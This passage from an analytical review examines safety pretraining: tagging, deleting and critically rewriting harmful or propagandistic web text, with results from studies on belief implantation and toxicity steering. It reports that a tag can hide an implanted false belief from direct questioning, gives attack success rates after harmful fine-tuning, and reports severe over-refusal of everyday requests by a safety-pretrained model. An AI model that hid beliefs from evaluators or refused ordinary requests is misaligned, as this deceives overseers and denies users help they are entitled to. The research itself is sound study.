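On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Sam and colleagues' models scored 12.7% with the earliest start and 6.0% with safe text only. The difference in knowledge may be much smaller than the difference in scores, which would weaken this result as an argument against deletion. Maini and colleagues ran nearly the same comparison and found no such gap. Their model trained on safe text alone scored 34.6%, and the one with all the rewritten data scored 33.3%. Sam and colleagues also gave their models no worked examples in the prompt, which makes a low score more likely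 to reflect trouble with the answer format.

The models whose interventions started earlier also trained on more synthetic text, because the interventions covered all 600 billion tokens in one model, the last 480 billion in another and the last 240 billion in a third. Sam and colleagues suggest that high-quality synthetic text explains why these models complied more often with harmless requests, and it could also explain part of the safety results. To isolate the effect of timing, a developer would have to give every model the same number of rewritten pages and pack them more densely into the runs that start late.

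### Toxic text with no warning

A model may learn what toxic text is without a warning. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of untagged text from 4chan. With 10% from 4chan, the model's replies to a standard set of prompts had a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100, against 41.4 for a model trained on clean text alone. But its toxicity was easier to reduce. The researchers found directions in the models' internal values that separated toxic from harmless text, and pushed the values away from the toxic side during generation. A weak push brought the 4chan model down to 16.3 and the clean model only to 36.3, at almost the same prediction loss (2.65 and 2.63). The benefit began to shrink when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%. Models trained with two kinds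 of toxicity tag from Prabhumoye and colleagues' work scored 19.0 and 22.0, with somewhat higher losses. This comparison is not quite fair, because the tagged models got a tag in the prompt and no push. When the 4chan model got only a written instruction to be respectful, it scored 29.1, worse than both tagged models, though it beat them on another set of prompts. So untagged toxic text can be useful, but mainly to a developer who will adjust the model's internal values during generation.

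### When every sentence is true

The scale would easily catch the leaflet about the dam, because its mentions of traitors and bribes resemble the sentence about a corrupt government, which scored 4. It would miss the Russian article on the Kerch bridge, because no item covers a misleading choice of facts. A brief mention of political beliefs earns a 2, so an honest article about the dispute over Crimea could easily score higher than the Russian propaganda. A developer who used this scale to find manipulation would mostly find political text.

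A better scale would solve only part of the problem, because scoring a page in chunks, like scoring single sentences, can miss a slanted selection of facts. If a web page listed forty real crimes by members of one minority and none by anyone else, the classifier would rate every chunk safe. Even a model that scores the whole page would need information about what the writer left out, such as how many crimes other people committed. The scorer would have to compare the page with other accounts of the same subject, which is far more work than reading it once.

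If someone did supply reliable labels, the scattered token would have one advantage over Korbak and colleagues' sentence tags. It marks the whole document, so nobody has to decide which of forty accurate entries is manipulative.

Using the token during generation would be harder. Suppose one in ten technical articles about the bridge is propaganda, and its opening paragraphs look just like those of the other nine. By the formula above, a well-trained model would give the warning a probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, in all ten. For a football report, the probability might be close to zero. Safe Beam Search would then favour candidates that move away from the subject of the bridge, when the reader needs a fuller account of it. With the list of crimes, the probability of a warning might rise as the list grew longer and more one-sided. By then every surviving candidate could contain most of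 the list, and the search cannot go back and add what is missing.

A verdict after the text seems better suited to this kind of manipulation. In a similar approach, Li, Tang and colleagues split every training document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small safety classifier add a verdict after each one, either safe or unsafe with the type of harm. They also used verdicts in post-training, so the finished assistant checks its own reply as it writes and stops after an unsafe verdict. This method needs no special search. With verdicts in both stages of training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% when the verdicts came only in post-training. Precision, the share of its unsafe verdicts that were right, fell from 97.8% to 94.9%.

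The method also held up when an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful answers, with an attack success rate of 7%. That figure applies to a hosted service, where the developer can mix some safety examples into the customer's data and prompt the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate was 79.5%, so verdicts would do little to protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

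For manipulation, the verdict could name the technique, such as "one-sided selection", which a single warning token can't do. But the verdict would have to cover the whole document. The classifier in this study judged each segment separately, so it would have passed all forty segments of the crime list.

Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial medical world in which harmless statements combine into a harmful answer. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on statements that certain drugs cause certain illnesses, which counted as ordinary information about side effects. They deleted all text that told a user which drug would cause a given illness, because that counted as harmful. When an attacker supplied the first word of the answer, the model still named a drug in 30.6% of cases, because it had inferred the reverse of the statements in its training data. Verdicts reduced this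 to 7.6%. This was possible because the harmful answer, once written, is visible in a single sentence, whereas a one-sided history of the Kerch bridge never produces such a sentence.

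## Whether labels change what a model takes as true

A tag can control when a model repeats a claim without controlling whether the model takes the claim as true. Suppose a developer tags the leaflet about the Lorvan dam, and the finished assistant never mentions any cracks. When a town below the dam asks for an emergency plan, the assistant writes one that assumes the wall could give way at any time, because it has still internalized the leaflet's claim. Tests that count toxic or unsafe replies can't detect whether a model believes a claim it doesn't repeat.

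Believing a claim, in what follows, means the same as internalizing it.

### Teaching a model which tag to rely on

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a tag can affect what a model believes. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family on facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most names with random aliases and wrote short definitions linking aliases to names, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where qwerty is the tag and xyz is the alias. The tags were random strings, so they had no meaning before training.

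In stage one, the model trained on definitions and, in separate documents, on questions and answers about the aliases. One tag always came with correct definitions and the other with wrong ones. For example, a wrong definition might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting separate documents.

In stage two, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. All of these definitions were correct, whatever their tag. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases.

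| Stage | People | Tag | Definition | Questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | Reliable | Correct | Yes |
| One | 1,000 | Unreliable | Wrong | Yes |
| One | 400 | None | None | Yes |
| Two | 320 | Reliable | Correct | No |
| Two | 320 | Unreliable | Correct | No |
| Two | 320 | Never seen before | Correct | No |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, choosing new tags and aliases each time. After stage two, the model answered more questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call the differences small but significant. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Yet the training loss on the definitions was essentially the same for both tags. The model had apparently memorised both sets equally well, but it used the definitions tagged as reliable more when answering questions.

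The unreliable tag did not completely stop the model from absorbing false definitions, even though the question-and-answer documents contradicted them. In stage one, the model did slightly worse on aliases with wrong definitions than on aliases with no definition.

When the researchers asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on definitions with the reliable tag. They are unsure why. When they trained on the data from both stages at once, the model did better with the reliable tag. The two-stage experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can learn to discount a bad source than that it can learn to favour a good one. Discounting may be enough for a developer who plans to tag only suspect pages.

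### When the tag has more effect

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how often the tags were right. At 50% accuracy, the tag made no difference, and its influence grew as accuracy rose. At 95%, the model internalized false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that showed which definitions were true.

A propagandist could exploit this by running a site that is accurate on most subjects, so that it earns a "reliable" tag and a model accepts its occasional falsehoods. Mistakenly tagging an honest page "unreliable" would make a model less likely to accept its true claims. But the strict classifier described earlier put most of its "unreliable" tags on honest pages, so training on them would do little to teach a model to distrust tagged pages.

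"Reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the other training documents. If most political text in a language repeats the government's account, the government's own tag could become the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar concern about conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions, which can support each other across many pages.

The effect also grew with model size and first became noticeable at one billion parameters. The researchers had expected this, because a model must have learned something about Socrates to detect that a definition is wrong. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. On a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed it. Current models are much larger, so they may respond to tags more strongly.

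The tag's effect also depended on its position, and was strongest when the tag came before the person's name. When the tag came last, the effect was weaker on ordinary questions and not significant on direct questions about names. This fits the earlier point that a warning at the end of a text comes too late to affect how a model learns the claims.

Words with an obvious meaning worked on only some questions. In a side experiment without stage one, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model internalized the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions on questions whose answer was a name, but not on questions about the person's life.

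#### Whether the tag acts during learning or later

A model could store each claim with its tag and check the tag when answering a question. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for this by training small classifiers on the model's internal state as it processed questions about aliases. With the standard word order, the classifiers could not recover which tag a definition had carried, so the model probably wasn't checking the tag at that point.

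The tag may instead change what the model learns from the definition. Each training example pushes the weights in some direction, called the gradient. After stage one, the gradient from a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the gradient from correct answers about that alias, so training on the definition also improved the answers. The two gradients were less similar with the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider this only part of an explanation, and they don't know why the gradients are similar.

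If tags do act during learning, that is another reason why correcting Voice of America's tag would require new training.

These results all come from toy data. The stage-one data also included hundreds of clear cases in which a tagged source was wrong, while a real corpus may contain few or no pages that refute a given piece of propaganda.

### Warnings on false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used text that looks more like ordinary web pages. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant, on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated one false claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They tested 24 false claims, usually one per model.

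The claims varied in plausibility. Some described events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others described events from earlier years that could have happened but didn't, or contained subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible were blatantly false, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

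To test belief, Slocum and colleagues checked whether each claim influenced how the model did other tasks. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens might wear out sooner. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns, and examined whether the trained model represented the claim internally the way it represents true statements.

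Most of the implanted beliefs were deep by these measures. A prompt asserting the same falsehood also affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Beliefs in egregious falsehoods were more fragile even after training. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

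#### Famous names made no difference

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to see whether a credible source increased belief. One version attributed the information to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third to nobody in particular. The three versions produced equal levels of belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

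Direct statements of the claim and consistency between documents mattered more, as did the number of documents. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, and egregious claims needed more. The Pravda network published far more articles than that in 2024, although it spread them over many claims.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility when the documents are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting information attributed to invented sources. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse that preference.

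#### Labels that said the text was false

Next, Slocum and colleagues added warnings to the documents. A short warning said that the document was synthetic and that someone had put it in the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also identified the false parts. In separate runs, they told the model that the information was false but that it should pretend it was true. They removed these additions before testing.

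| Addition to the training text | Belief in egregious falsehoods | Belief in more plausible falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Short warning above each document | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Longer warning that identifies the false parts | Weaker | Little or no change |
| Warning inside a chat | Weaker | No change |
| Instruction to pretend, above each document | Absent | Weaker on one difficult test |
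| Instruction to pretend, in a chat | Absent | Absent |

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the text was false, but training on the same documents still implanted the plausible claims. Ahdritz and Kleiman similarly found that models given documents in a prompt could identify the better source but often used the worse one.

The instruction to pretend worked much better, at least in chats. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training then changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A warning such as "this is false" gives the model no role to play, so the document's claims can still affect its ordinary answers.

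Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags may have worked better because other documents showed that the tagged definitions were wrong. Slocum and colleagues' model had no such documents about its new claim, but for an egregious falsehood it already had contrary knowledge from pretraining. That would explain why the warnings weakened belief in the false law of gravity but had little effect on belief in the claim about Roman concrete. The probability that the original model assigned to a claim also predicted how well training would implant it, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

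The leaflet's claim would count as plausible, since dams do crack. A tag such as "Partisan leaflet, claims unchecked" might therefore do little to stop a model from treating the claim as true, unless other pages in the corpus contradict it. The experiment is a severe test, though, because it concentrated 20 million tokens on one claim and presented them after all other training. Pretraining would mix the leaflet with trillions of tokens of other text.

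### A tag that hides a belief

The models that Slocum and colleagues trained also mentioned the implanted claims too often. One claim was that a drug for ALS, a disease of the nervous system, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. A model trained on this claim mentioned the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

To prevent this, they put a short, uninformative tag before every synthetic document and left the tag out of the loss, much as MeCo does with web addresses. They also mixed in ordinary web pages without the tag. In later conversations, where the tag was absent, the model mentioned the claim much less when answering distantly related questions, but believed it almost as strongly as before. Most of the deep beliefs described above came from models trained with this tag.

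The model had learned that documents after the tag discuss a certain subject, so it was less likely to raise the subject elsewhere. Nothing in the training suggested that the documents were wrong. Slocum and colleagues' tag changed how often the model brought up a claim, with little effect on belief. This is roughly the reverse of the result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose tags changed how much the model used a definition but not how well it predicted the definition's words.

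A developer testing an assistant could easily miss a belief hidden this way. When Slocum and colleagues told the trained models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the tag and web pages almost eliminated correct answers. A second model was better at identifying the belief when it questioned the trained model over several turns. The developer should therefore test for the leaflet's effect by asking for emergency plans and repair budgets, as well as whether the dam is cracking.

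Such an assistant could still be honest but wrong, and the tag would only make the error appear less often.

### A tag that switches a belief on

With enough training, a tag can have more influence on what a model treats as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 claims. A tag before each document stated the claim the document assumed. The researchers then put a new false claim in the tag and used the model as an ordinary assistant.

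An answer counted as showing belief if it followed the claim without citing the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers showed belief, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model also applied the claims to coding and estimation tasks, though in practical tasks it cited the prompt far more often than models trained on a single claim. It also abandoned the claims more easily when challenged.

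Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for following a claim without naming the tag as its source. This made the model look more convinced, but the reward came close to training directly on their measure of belief, which they acknowledge makes the measure less trustworthy. So they also used a tool that translates a model's internal state into words. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" were prominent when the original model processed a false claim in the tag, but not when the trained models did. This suggests that the trained models were doing more than obeying the tag, although beliefs that collapse under challenge are still shallow by Slocum and colleagues' standard.

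The experiment might also suggest a better label for manipulative text. If a tag states the leaflet's claim, the model can use the tag to predict the document without storing the claim as a fact about the world. A tag like "Claims unchecked" helps much less. The trained model kept most of its ability to tell real people and places from invented ones, which models trained on single claims tended to lose. But the main belief tests used claims that were absent from training, so a developer would still need to know whether the 10,000 claims in training affected the model's answers when the tag was absent.

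### Learning kinds of author

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting falsehoods as well as truths. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that a model still learns to tell them apart because it learns to distinguish kinds of author. A health agency and an encyclopedia cover different subjects but share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can group them under a truthful "persona", group conspiracy sites under an untruthful one, and continue a text according to the kind of author it seems to have.

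If this is right, the question alone should help predict whether a model's answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early open assistant, and trained small classifiers to predict from its internal state, before it answered, whether the answer would be truthful. The best classifier had an F1 score of about 65 out of 100, above chance but far from reliable.

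They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful or untruthful answers to some questions and tested it on different questions that shared no facts with the first set. As a control, they fine-tuned it on ordinary trivia. The table shows the percentage of answers that human readers judged truthful.

| Fine-tuning | New TruthfulQA questions | Another set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
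| Truthful answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The model seems to have learned a general way of answering, but Joshi and colleagues note a simpler possibility. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so a model can do well by learning to say no. On the other set of misconceptions, untruthful fine-tuning did clear damage, but the gain from truthful fine-tuning was well within the margin of error.

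#### True and false arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic, which let them control what a model could learn about each equation's author. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, and every equation began with its author's name. In one version of the data, some authors were mostly truthful about all operators and others were mostly untruthful. In another, each author was truthful about some operators and not about others.

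When some authors were consistently truthful, the model extended an author's habits to an operator it had never seen that author use. Without such authors, it showed no clear pattern and gave false answers even for the most truthful author tested.

When the model with consistent authors was about to answer for the least truthful of them, classifiers could recover the false answer from its internal state 96.4% of the time and the true answer 92.7% of the time. For an unrelated operation, the figures were 24.6% and 47.8%. The model apparently computed both answers and output the one that matched the author. A developer would want a tag on propaganda to work this way, so that the model could reproduce the source's claim without losing the correct one.

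#### Truth without a difference in style

Polished propaganda doesn't look like a conspiracy site, so grouping authors by style would not be enough. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed style as a cue by training small models on pairs of statements, such as a country's capital and a politician's nationality, in which either both statements were true or both had random answers. The models first memorised the usual answers. Much later, they developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones, and became less confident about the second answer when the first was false.

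Ravfogel and colleagues calculated how much this signal helps. If a fraction ρ of the pairs is true and there are very many possible answers, knowing whether a pair is true reduces the loss on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The benefit is greatest, at one bit, when half the pairs are true. It disappears when all of them are true, because there is nothing to distinguish. On this account, a model trained only on truthful text would benefit less from learning to recognize falsehood, which is an argument for keeping some false text in the data.

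Larger models show a related effect. Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer to a factual prompt about 4.6 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Strengthening the model's internal signal for truth restored some of the lost probability, so the false sentences had not erased the fact.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a set of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels mark events that the article itself presents as not having happened, rather than false claims made by the newspaper.

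"Truth" in the toy model means only the most common answer. If most pages in the corpus falsely said that the Lorvan dam was cracking, the same process would treat that claim as true and accurate denials as false.

#### What this predicts for tags

If models learn to distinguish kinds of author, a shared tag could help them connect unreliable sources that cover different subjects. Joshi and colleagues suggest that labels from fact-checking sites might already do this. Web addresses identify each source more precisely but don't link it to similar sources. A developer could label each document with both its web address and a broader tag for the kind of deception.

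The shared tag would have to correlate closely with falsehood. A "state-controlled" tag would not, because it also covers accurate reports about bees and football. Nor would a manipulation tag, because manipulative pages often contain true claims. A model that learned to discount everything after the tag would reject some facts along with the propaganda.

Tagging every false document could also weaken the signal that Ravfogel and colleagues studied. Suppose half the pairs are true and a tag identifies them with 90% accuracy. The tag reduces the benefit of working out the truth from the statements from 1 bit to about 0.47, and a perfect tag would reduce it to zero. The detailed tags in Higuchi and colleagues' artificial language had a comparable effect. Leaving some manipulative documents untagged might preserve the benefit of judging them by their content.

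Finally, the assistant has to answer as a truthful author when no tag is present. Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as using four-fifths, so teaching the assistant to do this may not take much data. But fine-tuning can only help if the model has kept the correct answer separate from the false one, and Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that it may not have done so for a plausible claim.

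### Falsehoods paired with corrections

A correction gives the model something true to learn, while a warning may not. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) propose adding small "doses" of labelled falsehoods to the fine-tuning data, each with its correction, so that the model learns to reject similar claims. They call this model immunization, after experiments in which people exposed to a weakened form of a misleading argument became better at resisting it.

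Raza and colleagues collected 1,611 fact-checked false claims about politics, health and science. They paired each claim with a correction based on the fact-checkers' work and mixed the pairs with 30,609 ordinary questions and answers, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples. They then fine-tuned four open assistants with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters.

On average, TruthfulQA accuracy rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of 200 new false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. General knowledge fell by half a point. The researchers also tried different doses on Mistral 7B:

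| Share of false claims | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 5%. Raza and colleagues recommend 5% to 10%, because 20% reduced general knowledge without further improving TruthfulQA scores.

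All 200 claims in the rejection test were false, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. TruthfulQA also tends to reward saying no, so neither test shows whether the models got better at telling true claims from false ones or just rejected more of them. Raza and colleagues recognise the danger of excessive refusal, but they did not measure how often the models rejected true claims that sounded suspicious. This check would be essential for manipulation, because a genuine warning about a dam can sound a lot like a false one.

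They also compared the immunized models only with the original ones, so the improvement could have come from the false claims, the corrections or the ordinary questions. A useful control would be a model trained on the corrections alone. If it did equally well, the developer would not need to include the falsehoods.

The method transferred across subjects to some extent. A model trained only on health claims rejected 84.2% of new health claims, 68.5% of science claims and 61.8% of political ones. The original models rejected between 41.5% and 51.0% of a mixed set. Raza and colleagues attribute the transfer to persuasive patterns that recur across subjects, such as invented citations, emotional language and questions that assume a falsehood, but a general tendency to reject claims would also produce transfer. The researchers did not test whether the immunized models used fewer of these patterns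 in their own writing.

The results also don't establish what the models believed. Raza and colleagues describe immunization as training response behaviour, and their tests measured responses to questions and claims. An immunized model might reject the leaflet when shown it but still write an emergency plan for a failing dam. Slocum and colleagues' indirect tasks would be a better test of what a model believes.

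Corrections are harder to write for manipulation that contains no false statement. One pattern that Raza and colleagues list is implying a cause through timing, as in "Shortly after the vaccine rollout, deaths increased". The deaths may really have increased, so a correction would have to dispute the implied cause. Misleading wording can also remain after someone corrects a number. The list of forty real crimes by members of one minority contains no individual claim to correct.

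Asking a model for an estimate could still show what it had learned from the list. A researcher could train one model on the page with a tag, another on the page without one, and a third on neither version, then ask each what share of the country's crime the minority commits. If the tagged model's estimate were as inflated as the untagged model's, the tag would have failed, even if the model never repeated the list.

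## Rewriting harmful pages as critical or educational text

Critical rewriting removes the original page and trains the model on another model's account of what is wrong with it, whereas a correction leaves the falsehood in the training data and puts the truth beside it. Maini and colleagues did critical rewriting on a large scale in the project that also tested the scattered warning token. They turned unsafe pages into three datasets: SafeWeb, which explains harmful material to children; RefuseWeb, in which an assistant turns down harmful requests; and Moral Education, which consists of short articles on ethics.

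### Unsafe pages as lessons for children

SafeWeb contains about 100 billion tokens. Its source pages scored 1 to 3 on the safety scale. Llama 3.1 8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, rewrote each page in one of twelve formats chosen at random. The paper prints the instructions for seven of them: a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, an inspirational talk, a children's video, a conversation between two friends and a conversation between a parent and child. All seven are meant for middle-school children, aged about 11 to 14.

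Most of the instructions require the rewriter to keep every main idea but remove or rephrase whatever is harmful, traumatic or "propaganda-like". The rewriter also has to explain why each sensitive idea is sensitive, just before or just after mentioning it. Every sentence has to be safe for someone who reads only that sentence, and the text usually has to end on a reassuring or uplifting note.

Maini and colleagues developed these instructions by trial and error. When they asked for a summary that avoided explicit details, the model often left out critical details. Asking for a disclaimer and an educational tone sometimes produced text that was too wordy and still lacked key points. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud, with every line safe out of context, preserved more of the content. They used GPT-4o to write model answers and improve the instructions, but they don't report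 how many facts the rewriting keeps.

The rule about single sentences suits manipulative text better than a disclaimer at the top. Pretraining splits long documents into pieces, which can separate a disclaimer from the claims it covers. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a warning above each document also did little to stop a model from believing plausible claims that the document asserted at length. Under the sentence rule, "They have silenced every honest engineer" would have to become something like "A leaflet accuses the government of silencing engineers but names none of them." Because the model would never train on the bare accusation, the rule might keep it from picking up the belief as well as the style, but Maini and colleagues did not test for belief.

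The rule does not prevent a document from manipulating readers through its selection of facts. In the list of forty real crimes by members of one minority, every sentence may already be safe on its own. The rewriter is given only the page, so it would probably keep the forty crimes and add some gentle remarks about violence.

### What happened to a lynching postcard

The paper's example is a page from a picture archive showing a postcard of a lynching. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains it. The paper includes only the start of the conversation, and the table compares that excerpt with the original caption.

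| Original caption | Rewritten conversation |
|---|---|
| Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| Three Black victims, two still hanging and one on the ground | "some people hanging from trees" |
| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | No mention of souvenirs |
| No explanation | Racism, and a lack of understanding and respect |
| No judgement | "very hurtful things" |

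The rewrite adds a parent who connects lynching with racism and condemns it, and it removes the archive's clutter, such as an invitation to sign in and comment. A model that trains on the conversation gets an example of how to talk to a child about an atrocity.

The rewrite omits the place, the year and the number of victims, and neither speaker says that the victims were Black. It also leaves out the souvenirs, which are strong evidence of how widely people accepted lynching. These losses are serious, even if some of the missing facts come up later in the conversation. The phrase "a lack of understanding and respect" makes the murders sound almost like bad manners. The rewriter also wrongly added trees, which the caption doesn't mention, when the mob in Duluth used a lamp post.

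This page was a poor candidate for critical rewriting because the caption stated facts about a crime without defending it or trying to manipulate the reader. The classifiers presumably flagged the page for its subject, and the rewriter then made an accurate page vaguer. Rewriting real propaganda might remove less of value, since more of its claims are false or unsupported.

### Refusals and moral lessons from the worst pages

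Maini and colleagues turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful based on the page and an assistant declines. Under the instructions, the assistant should acknowledge the request without judging the person, say that it can't help, briefly explain what is wrong and, where appropriate, suggest an alternative. The list of harms includes deception and disinformation. For variety, they replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher.

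The same Llama model then turned these dialogues into the Moral Education dataset. Its instructions were to write third-person articles that could appear on an educational website or an ethics blog, about the ethical principle rather than the particular request.

The leaflet about the Lorvan dam would probably become a request for an inflammatory leaflet followed by a refusal, and then an article on why stirring up fear is wrong. Little would remain of the dam, the levy or the way the leaflet works. A model could learn from this not to write such leaflets, but it would learn much less about recognising them. The most blatant propaganda would therefore not be rewritten in a way that explains its methods.

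### Attack success rates, one dataset at a time

Maini and colleagues added the datasets one after another to see what each contributed. They measured attack success after post-training and harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, as in their tests of the warning token.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Change from row above, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8% | – |
| Safest pages only (score 0) | 43.8% | +5.0 |
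| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 |

Training on the safest pages alone gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues think a model trained without unsafe text fails to learn how to respond to it. Sam and colleagues reused the three datasets and found something similar. Before post-training and under ordinary decoding, their model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four.

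Adding the rewritten pages more than made up for that, giving a result 5.2 points better than with raw data. The comparison with raw data is fairer for a developer deciding whether to rewrite pages or leave them alone. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their figures it made the smallest difference of the three datasets. If the 23.0% given earlier for this last step is correct, it contributed even less, only 2.1 points. General ability hardly changed, averaging 42.8% across nine standard tests with raw data and 42.9% with everything added.

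The experiment can't show what each dataset would do alone, because no model was trained on moral education without the refusals, or on the refusals without SafeWeb. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble the test, in which a user makes a harmful request and the model should decline. Practice at refusing is useful, but better refusals are weak evidence that a model understands what is wrong with a text.

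The amount of clean synthetic text is another possible explanation, because it grew along with the moral commentary. Lesson-like formats can help a model even without such commentary. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, rewrote ordinary web pages in various formats and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. Models trained on the tutorial mix averaged 14.30 over twelve tests and those trained on the question-and-answer mix averaged 14.45, compared with 13.77 for the best ordinary web corpus. These tests measure ability rather than safety.

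Sam and colleagues point out that their safest models weren't always the ones with the most synthetic text, so volume is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that the criticism helped, since all the models trained on safety data got the same kinds of it. A comparison with a neutral paraphrase of the same pages, in the same formats and quantity, is still missing. If the paraphrase reduced attack success just as much, the disclaimers and explanations would be unnecessary.

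#### Facts that survive the criticism

Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial medical world and compared deletion with critical rewriting, which described the outcome of taking a drug as dangerous. Rewriting did worse than deletion at stopping a model from naming the drug that causes a given illness.

| Treatment of harmful statements | Attacker supplies the first word | After harmless fine-tuning |
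|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Critical rewriting | 43.0% | 62.0% |

The rewritten statements presumably still connected the drug to the illness, so the model learned the connection along with the warning. The rewriter was a set of templates and the models were very small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap would be in a real system. The result is still compatible with the ablation, because Maini and colleagues mostly measured whether a model would comply, while the medical test depended on whether it had learned a particular fact. Critical rewriting could make a model less likely to write the leaflet and still teach it the leaflet's claims.

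Maini and colleagues measured neither honesty nor persuasive style, and a fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is compatible with no change in either.

### Lecturing and over-refusal

Much of the text in the three datasets has the same tone: patient, reassuring and quick to explain why something is sensitive. Some of the instructions also call for persuasion. The inspirational talk should contain relatable stories and end with a call to action, and the children's video should have an "uplifting message". A model could learn to write uplifting text instead of alarming text like the leaflet's, without writing any more plainly. Running a propaganda detector on SafeWeb, and on ordinary articles written by a model trained on it, would help show whether this happens.

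Maini and colleagues give conflicting accounts of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They report "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but write in their evaluation section that safety pretraining doesn't seem to reduce helpfulness or increase over-refusal. In the caption to the same results, they write that it makes the model more helpful. In the abstract of the conference version, they mention only that performance on general tasks did not fall.

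The over-refusal results come from 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals. A reply that spent its first paragraph on how sensitive the subject is and then gave the information would probably count as helpful. We can therefore learn little about lecturing from this test, whichever explanation of over-refusal is right.

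Li, Tang and colleagues tested the released safety model on more ordinary requests and described its over-refusal as severe. They compared it with a model of the same size that had standard pretraining.

| Test | Standard model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful replies to everyday requests | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Preferred to a reference model's answers | 23.3% | 38.0% |
| Follows exact instructions on form | 27.4% | 13.1% |

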